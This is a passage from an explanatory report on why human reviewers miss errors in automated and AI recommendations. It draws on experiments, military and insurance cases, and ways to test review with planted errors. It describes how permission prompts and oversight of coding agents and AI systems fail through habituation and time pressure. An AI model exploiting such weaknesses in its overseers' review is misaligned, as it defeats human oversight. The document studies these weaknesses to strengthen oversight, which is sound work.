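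Forcing people to slow down may help, as Caruso and colleagues cite work in which forced delays reduced the shift. Asking people to be careful may not be enough. Conspicuous distractors can make people quit a search early, and *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy* (Lawrence, Cochrane and colleagues, 2023) found that asking for accuracy over speed changed the size of this effect but did not eliminate it.

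The low-prevalence effect may be smaller in AI review than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, which reminded them that targets were rare. Many reviewers of AI decisions never learn whether they were right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to count borderline cases as targets. The effect can also be absent when the task is easy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, in a task where people made few errors overall.

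### Habituation to repeated prompts

*Habituation* is a weaker response to something after repeated exposure. It depends on how often a person has seen a prompt, not on how often the prompt signals danger, so it can happen even when errors are common. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes a study in which the time people spent looking at a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures.

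At an average reading speed, a person can read about 60 words in 15 seconds and about 8 in 2 seconds. Some of the drop from 15 seconds to 2 is sensible, since nobody needs to read the same text three times. But a permission prompt keeps the same layout while the command inside it changes, so a programmer who has stopped reading the prompt will miss the command, which is the only part that matters.

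This response is partly involuntary. The review also describes brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped significantly the second time people saw a warning. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* links warning fatigue to this drop. Reviewers may therefore look straight at a repeated prompt but process less of it than they did the first time.

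People habituated to one kind of notification may pay less attention to a new warning that resembles it, according to *When information security depends on font size*. *Trained to accept?* tested variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made people slightly less likely to consent, but the stronger pattern was that users seemed to blindly accept dialogs that looked familiar.

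The effects of habituation and rarity are hard to separate in Anthropic's study because, after 50 harmless prompts, a tester has both seen the same dialog 50 times and learned that danger is rare. An experiment could separate them by making dangerous commands common throughout a long session. If testers still caught fewer of these commands as the session went on, rarity would not explain the decline.

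Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A coding agent that used such approvals to decide which commands to run without asking would keep running commands that the user had approved without paying attention.

### Looking at the wrong evidence

Some reviewers miss errors even when they take their time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent at their own pace. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a fault but passed the supplied tests. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

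Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. That gap overstates how much looking longer helps, because diagnosing and repairing a fault also takes time. How participants used their time explains more than how long they spent. The table divides the 43 tasks in which the fault remained.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
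|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but different risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not repair it | 4 |

Only the six participants' tasks in the top row involved no checking beyond the minimum. In one task, the agent's code for a running bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example gave no sign of the fault, however often the participant did it, so in the diffusion model's terms that check had a drift rate of zero.

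Participants rarely knew that they had checked the wrong thing. In 34 of the 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers who feel sure of the code have no reason to keep checking it, even when they have time left.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants also fixed more faults in the second half of the session (51%) than in the first (28%), after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of those checks exposed the fault, and participants understood the results better. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

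A recent failure also seemed to make people look harder, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If the pattern holds, one faultless task may be enough to restore a reviewer's trust, much faster than fatigue builds up.

Reviewers sometimes miss errors because the screen doesn't show the evidence they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, users had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The user would have to open the script to see that code, no matter how long they studied the prompt.

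Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line. Users may reject more plans partly because they can understand what a plan proposes.

### Doctors and a failing AI system

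*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart-sound experiment whose design ruled out several of these explanations. The researchers asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. Participants could replay each recording as often as they wanted. Half of the recordings were abnormal, so targets were common, and the evidence was in the recording.

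The researchers told participants that the AI system was 96% accurate, then made its advice worse over four blocks of ten recordings. It was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All of the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the AI's errors there. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the advice. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, and from the second block onward it was higher than participants' accuracy with advice. They could still judge the sounds, but the advice led some of them to abandon correct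 answers.

In the last block, people who had answered before seeing the advice were right 52% of the time after seeing it, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice straight away. With only 24 people in each group, this difference could easily be smaller in a larger trial. In the medicine puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, by contrast, answering first made people follow fewer flawed recommendations.

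Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the AI system's declining reliability unprompted, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The signs should have been strong, because a doctor who was right about 80% of recordings unaided would have disagreed with the AI on about 3 of the first 10 recordings and 8 of the last 10.

Participants may have blamed themselves for the disagreements. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers fell although their accuracy did not, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the system.

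An AI system seldom falls from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, as it did in this experiment. The participants also had no patient to examine and often had little experience, with 46% reporting no professional experience. But a subtler fault would give a doctor fewer disagreements to notice, and a doctor on a busy ward would have less time to replay the recording.

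## What do records of operators working against the clock show?

Accident records cover decisions made under stakes that no laboratory can reproduce, and a few report the time available. But investigators start out knowing only that one decision went badly wrong, and they have to reconstruct what the operator could see and how long they had. Schlicker and colleagues, by contrast, could count the errors their physicians missed because the researchers had planted them.

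### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men on board. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

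The crew had to judge whether the object really was a missile. The table lists the evidence that could have corrected the system. The last column is an inference from the inquiry's findings.

| Evidence | Why the crew did not have it | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The jet's reply to an encrypted identification signal | The jet's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that its crew could not see | No |
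| The jet's reply to a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes | No |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery | Perhaps |
| A change in the jet's flight path | The crew fired first | Yes |

The last row suggests that the short window may not fully explain what happened. The inquiry judged that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's path was changing. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The summary gives the time available but not how much of it the crew used, so they may have run out of time or may have stopped gathering evidence early, as their training encouraged.

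Patriot's settings also made a mistake more likely. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. The crew's training had likewise focused on generic threats instead of false alarms.

False alarms were the greater danger in the 2003 Iraq war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles against some 41,000 coalition flights, about one missile for every 4,600 flights. If Patriot had mistaken just one in 4,600 friendly flights for a missile, it would have raised as many false alarms as true ones. The board described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

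In a second incident, Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Of the 11 targets that American Patriot units fired on in the war, 2 (18%) were friendly. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed both losses for the Army Research Laboratory and found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified some objects. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. Crews practised fixed drills, and the army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

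Hawley diagnoses automation bias but warns against blaming operators too much for doing what the army had trained them to do. The stricter definition of automation bias discussed earlier, which requires that contrary evidence was available, only partly fits the Tornado case, because the crew could have waited but could not have got a reply from a transponder that wasn't working.

The official accounts also differ over the cause. According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The Defense Science Board concluded that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. Investigators cannot determine from one accident how much each factor mattered, because they cannot rerun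 it with a working transponder or an extra minute to decide.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat, according to *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988).

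The captain could not give all of those minutes to the aircraft, because his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how a forward gun jammed and the captain ordered a turn so hard that loose objects flew around the bridge and the combat information centre, where the crew tracked aircraft.

The crew made several checks, some of them quick. A sailor looked for the airliner in the published flight schedule and reported no such flight. The room was dark, the schedule spanned time zones and the flight was late. The ship also radioed the aircraft several times and got no answer. Crew members reported that it was sending a military identification signal, but the official investigation found that the signal was civilian, according to ADST, an archive of American diplomatic history. The ship's radar system recorded the aircraft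 climbing while crew members reported it descending.

The crew in the Tornado case trusted a machine that was wrong, while people on the Vincennes misread or misreported correct data from the machine. With more time, a reviewer might have rechecked the altitude and caught the contradiction, but might also have kept relying on colleagues' reports.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the captain partly on grounds of time. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes him as saying that the captain could hardly protect his ship and clear up every ambiguity in the time available. Crowe thought it reasonable to assume that the contact was connected with the gunboat attack until proven otherwise, and no such proof came. In the diffusion model, this assumption is a starting-point bias towards "hostile", which has the most effect when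 time is short.

Crowe also argued that the crew's mistakes, even taken together, were not decisive, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported. If he was right, accurate reports would not have saved the airliner, and the captain's starting assumption mattered more than the quality of the evidence.

The closest comparison is another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, whose captain tracked the same aircraft during the same minutes and judged that it was not a threat. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and the frigate was not in a gun battle. Still, it suggests that a few minutes could be enough for a crew with fewer other demands to judge correctly.

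### Pilots and collision alerts

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When it calculates that another aircraft is roughly 15 to 35 seconds from a possible collision, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. The calculation assumes that they begin to respond within 5 seconds. The standard procedure is to follow the advice without verifying it first, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Aviation authorities have in effect decided that pilots don't have time to check the advice.

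Pilots do not always behave as the designers assumed. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, compared the assumption with recordings of real encounters near Boston:

| Pilot's response to the alert | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| As prompt and vigorous as TCAS assumes | 13% |
| In the right direction, but slower or gentler | 63% |
| In the opposite direction | 24% |

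An average response time would have hidden the last group. Radar tracks cannot show why pilots responded in these ways, and some of the responses may have been sensible, because a pilot who can see the other aircraft has evidence that TCAS lacks.

A collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 had a different cause. A controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend. Seven seconds later, the airliner's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb, while the TCAS on a cargo jet issued a command to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds later, killing all 71 people on board. The airliner's crew had enough time to follow the TCAS command, so the main difficulty was deciding which of two conflicting instructions to trust. They had little time to decide, but a clear rule would have made the decision unnecessary. Guidance at the time was less clear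 than it is now.

### Drivers taking back control

In a partly automated car, the driver may have to take over when the system reaches its limits. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 people took to do this in a simulator at motorway speed, when there was no emergency.

| What the driver was doing | Median | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
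| Watching the road | 4.6 s | 2.0 s | 25.8 s |
| Reading | 6.1 s | 3.2 s | 21.0 s |

The slowest drivers needed several times as long as the typical driver. Some of them probably took their time because nothing was wrong, and people usually respond faster in urgent situations, so these figures are a poor guide to emergencies. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found average take-over times from less than one second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers' times also varied more in studies with longer averages.

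The spread in takeover times matters because a deadline has to suit slow drivers as well as typical ones. Suppose takeover times have a median of 6 seconds and their usual long right tail, with an invented spread that puts the mean at 6.8 seconds. If the car gives 7 seconds' warning, 38% of drivers will be too late. Giving 95% of them enough time would take almost 14 seconds' warning.

Takeover time is mostly non-decision time, as defined for the bank's reviewer. A driver with both hands on the wheel may not yet know what the car is about to hit. A driver who meets the deadline has therefore responded, but not necessarily correctly.

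Sharing control with a machine may also slow a person's own response. *Shared control impairs cognitive control* (Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues, 2025) used a standard laboratory test of self-control, in which people must stop an action when it becomes inappropriate. Participants in such tests usually do all the stopping themselves, but here an AI often, though not always, stopped the action for them, much as a partly automated car usually brakes for its driver. With shared control, people stopped significantly more slowly, even when the AI did not intervene.

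Many human reviewers are in a similar position, because other safeguards usually catch problems first. When a reviewer has a veto, any delay in using it takes up time that may already be short. The experiment tested simple actions that people stop almost immediately, so it does not show that a payment reviewer would be slower to reject a fraud. But it is a reason not to assume that people stop as quickly when they are the backup as when they are solely responsible.

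### Insurance doctors and the 1.2-second denial

Cigna doctors signed denials at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A business decision, rather than a threat such as an incoming missile, limited their review time. Cigna calls its matching software PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The doctors had to decide whether the treatment was medically necessary, and much of the evidence was in the patient's file. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see the file.

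The average of 1.2 seconds per claim could include a few careful reviews, but doctors can have spent a full minute on at most 2% of the claims, and four minutes on at most 0.5%. Even to reach 2%, they would have had to spend no time at all on the rest.

Internal plans suggest that Cigna did not expect the doctors to change much. In 2014, the company considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list and estimated that it would then deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year, saving about $2.4 million. Cigna may have allowed for some disagreement by doctors in that estimate, but Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that neither a doctor nor a nurse reviewed these claims.

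One patient, himself a doctor, challenged Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although the test itself had documented one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer examined the patient's medical record and found that the test was justified. Speed can explain the first doctor's mistake, but it less easily explains the second's, which looks like poor judgement or a badly written rule.

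Debby Day, a doctor elsewhere in the company, described what she caught by reviewing cases more slowly. Nurses prepared the requests for pre-treatment approval that she reviewed. According to Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly*, she found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day's correction avoided an almost certain denial. She said her managers warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. People made these errors, not software, but a reviewer has to open the file to catch either kind.

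#### Cigna's reply

Cigna disputes that PxDx is designed to refuse care. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, the company describes PxDx as simple code matching, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients have already had. Cigna pays 94% of these claims automatically, and the ones it refuses make up less than 1% of all its claims. A doctor's office can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and most patients do not have to pay when a refusal stands. The company also says that its medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match.

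These points concern how much harm the refusals did, but they do not explain how a doctor could judge medical necessity in about a second. The 94% counts the claims on which no doctor had to act, so it does not measure how accurate the refusals were. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

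#### The court's ruling

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, by the patients' account, doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per request and so could not even oversee the algorithm.

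The judge did not find that this had happened. At that stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients could not pursue the complaints about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence, which they did not rebut, that it had never used the system on their claims. These patients evidently could not tell from a refusal how Cigna had reached it.

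By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the case, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027. Those documents may eventually show how often a doctor looked at a proposed denial and refused to sign it, which no published figure does.

### Target lists in Gaza

The best-known claim about review time in war comes from Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They said the army had accepted the system's lists after checking a sample and finding it right about 90% of the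 time.

Twenty seconds can be enough to hear whether a voice in a recording is male. This check would expose an error if the system had marked a woman, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. But it could not reveal that the system had wrongly marked a man, even if the operator spent ten minutes on it.

The officers' workload also casts doubt on lack of time as the whole explanation. One officer reported handling dozens of targets a day at 20 seconds each. Even 50 would take less than 17 minutes in total. Officers had other duties, and commanders were pressing for more targets, but on this account the army had chosen not to require a fuller check, and the officers were not simply too busy to make one.

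The Israeli military rejected the account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. The testimony is anonymous, and the military has not published logs that would show how long the examinations took. Both accounts could be partly true, since analysts may not always carry out the independent examinations the rules require.

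### A thousand targets in a day

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help find and process targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

It is tempting to divide 24 hours by 1,000 and conclude that each target got 86 seconds of review. That is only the average interval between targets. If N people are reviewing at any moment and each target needs k separate reviews, the average time for one review is at most

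86 seconds × N / k

The table assumes that the reviewers do nothing else and that all the work takes place within those 24 hours.

| People reviewing at any moment | One review per target | Three reviews per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 s | 29 s |
| 20 | 29 min | 10 min |
| 200 | 4.8 h | 1.6 h |

Reviewers could also have examined many of the targets weeks before the war, which would make even the largest of these figures too low. But if a few senior officers gave the final approval, that step could have been very short however many analysts had worked on the file. The division worked for the Cigna director because all 121,000 denials carried one doctor's name. Without staffing figures, the Maven total could reflect either hurried or careful review.

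One of the war's strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

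The reported causes would call for different remedies. If the file contained only an old image from before the building became a school, a reviewer could have studied it all day and still approved the strike. If somebody had raised a warning, the evidence existed but people failed to pass it on or act on it. Time pressure could have contributed to either, for example by discouraging a request for a newer image. The public record does not yet show whether it did.

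### Why these records give no catch rate

The times reported in these cases measure different things, so they are hard to compare with one another or with the time windows in the experiments.

| Case | Reported time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | about 1 min | The review window |
| USS Vincennes | 3 min 40 s | Time from first warning to decision, shared with another fight |
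| Cigna | 1.2 s | Average time used per denial |
| Lavender | about 20 s | Time that officers recall using |
| Maven | 86 s | Interval between targets |

A reported time can still prove that a particular check did not happen if it is shorter than the minimum time the check would take. Nobody can open a patient's file, read it and weigh the diagnosis in 1.2 seconds, so nearly all of the 300,000 claims went without that check. The same reasoning applies to a single step. A Patriot crew that needs two minutes to reach headquarters through a neighbour's radio cannot consult headquarters in a one-minute window.

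More time would not necessarily have made the check succeed, since the Vincennes crew had time to consult the flight schedule and still got the wrong answer.

These records also don't give a catch rate, which requires the number of wrong recommendations that operators rejected as well as the number they approved. Patriot crews fired on two friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The crews caught none of the misclassifications if those were the only two they had to judge, but 90% if they also held fire on 18 others. The published accounts of the losses are consistent with both figures, because correctly holding fire doesn't lead to a board of inquiry.

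Appeals against insurance denials leave a similar gap. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. In a different Cigna programme, for approvals before treatment under Medicare Advantage, about 80% of appealed denials were overturned, according to a congressional letter that ProPublica reported. If the same share applied to PxDx, 1,000 denials would lead to 50 appeals, of which 40 would succeed. The other 950 denials might all be right or all be wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. The top of that range is implausible because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but the appeals alone aren't enough to calculate a narrower range.

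Most approvals are never even appealed. No one has reason to investigate when a reviewer approves a correct recommendation, and often no one investigates a wrong one if the harm is small, delayed or falls on someone who does not complain. Investigators therefore see a small and unusual selection of failures, and seldom see how long reviewers spent on the thousands of similar cases that were never investigated.

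## How can review be tested and redesigned when time is short?

An organisation can use a *seeded-error test* to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch, which accident reports and appeals leave unknown. It inserts recommendations it knows are wrong into a reviewer's normal work and records how many the reviewer rejects. Some American safety rules already require this, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process, alongside real samples, test samples whose known results are withheld from them.

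### Planting errors

To test its review window, the bank could plant 100 old frauds among legitimate payments, have the AI system recommend releasing them, and make sure no money moves if a reviewer approves one. It would randomly assign each payment a window of, say, 5, 10 or 60 seconds, so that hard cases don't cluster in one window. For each window, it would record the share of planted frauds that reviewers caught, the share of legitimate payments they wrongly rejected, and the share of cases that ran out of time.

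Real errors are too scarce to do this job. A thousand ordinary payments with a 2% error rate contain only about 20 frauds, and the bank would have to investigate every approved payment to find the ones its reviewers missed. With n known errors and a measured catch rate c, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

This approximation fails when reviewers catch everything, so the last row of the table uses an exact calculation.

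| Errors caught | Plausible range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 28% to 72% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 200 of 400 | 45% to 55% |
| 30 of 30 | 90% to 100% |

Reviewers who catch all 30 planted errors could therefore still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. Comparing review windows takes more planted errors than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 55% to 45%, the bank would need about 400 per window.

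Lijo ran a small version of this test on an AI reviewer, but varied how many figures it could look up rather than how much time it had. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Each level had only 25 errors, so the difference between one lookup and three could easily be due to chance.

Planting many errors also distorts the test, because people search harder when errors are common. Adding 100 frauds to 1,000 payments raises the error rate from 2% to 11%. To hold the rate to 3%, the bank would have to spread the 100 frauds among 9,700 ordinary payments. Reviewing them all would take about 27 hours at ten seconds per payment, or about 650 hours at four minutes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* adds that such tests probably overstate detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

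Few published results show how well people review AI output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. AI companies have let outsiders plant failures to test their automatic monitors, but according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, nobody has published a comparable test of the staff who review what those monitors flag.

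### Finding out why reviewers miss errors

Approval rates and time on screen cannot replace tests with planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant. This pattern may be a sign of fading attention, but it may also mean that reviewers have become quicker at a familiar task. Reviewers can meet a required minimum time by leaving the page open. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people can game such measures and that collecting them is a form of workplace surveillance.

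With planted errors, an organisation can change one condition at a time. These invented results come from reviewers at the bank:

| Condition | Catch rate | False rejection rate | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work, 10 seconds | 30% | 2% | 1.5 |
| Reviewers know that errors are present, 10 seconds | 45% | 5% | 1.5 |
| Reviewers know that errors are present, 2 minutes | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |

The warning raised the catch rate by half but left d-prime unchanged, so reviewers only became stricter. The longer window raised d-prime, so lack of time was a cause. If the longer window had also left d-prime unchanged, the bank would have to consider whether its reviewers could judge these cases at all, or whether the screen showed them the evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch without the machine's help, which would test their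 ability more directly.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If a recommendation distorts the reviewer's judgement, one remedy is to hide it. Berger and colleagues tested a rule in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. Where people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent,

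accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h)

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong but both people are right. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right.

In the aircraft experiment described earlier, people were right about 89% of the time and the automated aid about 90%. The table compares the measured result when people saw the aid's advice with the formula's prediction for separate judgements.

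| Per 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong | Wrong recommendations approved | Right recommendations rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person sees the advice (measured) | 27 | 54 | 81 |
| Separate judgements (calculated) | 21 | 11 | 32 |

About 188 of the 1,000 cases would need a second person. The calculated row is optimistic, because some pairs of aircraft are hard for everyone. If the second person always made the same mistakes as the first, there would be 110 errors, more than when the advice is displayed.

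Berger and colleagues tested the rule by recombining people's real answers from their ten datasets. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than showing people the advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. Low performers gained the most. The rule also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons in which the AI explained its answer. It did worse in three, all from a task in which people working alone were barely better than chance. The second person had to decide about 20% to 50% of cases.

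As a check on the AI, however, the rule was weaker. Compared with displaying the AI's advice, it made the final answer correct about 10 percentage points more often when the AI was right, but about 12 points less often when the AI was wrong. The rule overturns the AI only if two people independently contradict it, so it rejects fewer recommendations, whether right or wrong. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the rule still improved overall accuracy. Per 1,000 cases, it led to roughly 80 fewer needless rejections and 27 more accepted errors. An organisation that considers a missed error more than three times as bad as a needless rejection would have been worse off with the rule.

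The formula's assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in breast screening, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are difficult for AI too.

A version that needs only one person has them answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, then lets them change their mind. The evidence for this is mixed. In the medicine puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, it made hurried people slower but less likely to follow flawed recommendations. It did not help doctors facing a failing AI system in the heart-sound experiment.

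Answering a question before seeing an AI's advice can give reviewers little protection against wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, but when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer only 65% of the time. They resisted 92% of wrong advice that had no supporting citation, but only 35% of wrong advice that had one.

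In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 800 assessments of throat disease before and after seeing an AI system's findings. They corrected 99 wrong answers and changed 43 right ones to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, well below the AI's 71%. The main problem in this study was that clinicians followed the AI too little.

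These results don't contradict Berger and colleagues, whose rule doesn't let reviewers revise an answer after seeing the AI's. Writing down a first opinion may do little if the reviewer can then drop it. The quality of a first opinion also depends on the reviewer's ability, and a reviewer with two seconds will not form a useful one.

### Reviewing fewer cases for longer

Suppose the bank has 2,000 seconds of reviewer time for 1,000 payments. It could give every payment 2 seconds, or have software choose 200 payments for 10 seconds each. The overall catch rate under the second plan is

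catch rate = share of errors selected × catch rate on selected cases

The table uses the payment reviewer whose cases vary in clarity. The reviewer knows how common fraud is among the payments they see and follows the best rule for rejecting, given that a missed fraud is ten times as bad as a needless rejection. The last column counts both kinds of mistake on that scale, with a needless rejection as 1.

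| Plan | Frauds selected, of 20 | Frauds stopped | Legitimate payments stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payments, 2 s each | 20 | 1.8 | 13 | 194 |
| 200 at random, 10 s each | 4 | 1.8 | 7 | 189 |
| 200 chosen by software that finds 70% of frauds | 14 | 10.4 | 29 | 125 |
| 200 chosen by software that finds 90% of frauds | 18 | 14.3 | 37 | 93 |

Approving everything unread would cost 200, so the first two plans achieve almost nothing. Good selection gives the reviewer more time per case and makes fraud common enough among those cases that weaker evidence justifies a rejection. However, the 70% software misses 6 frauds, which nobody will see. The example also favors selection by assuming that the chosen payments are no harder to judge than the rest.

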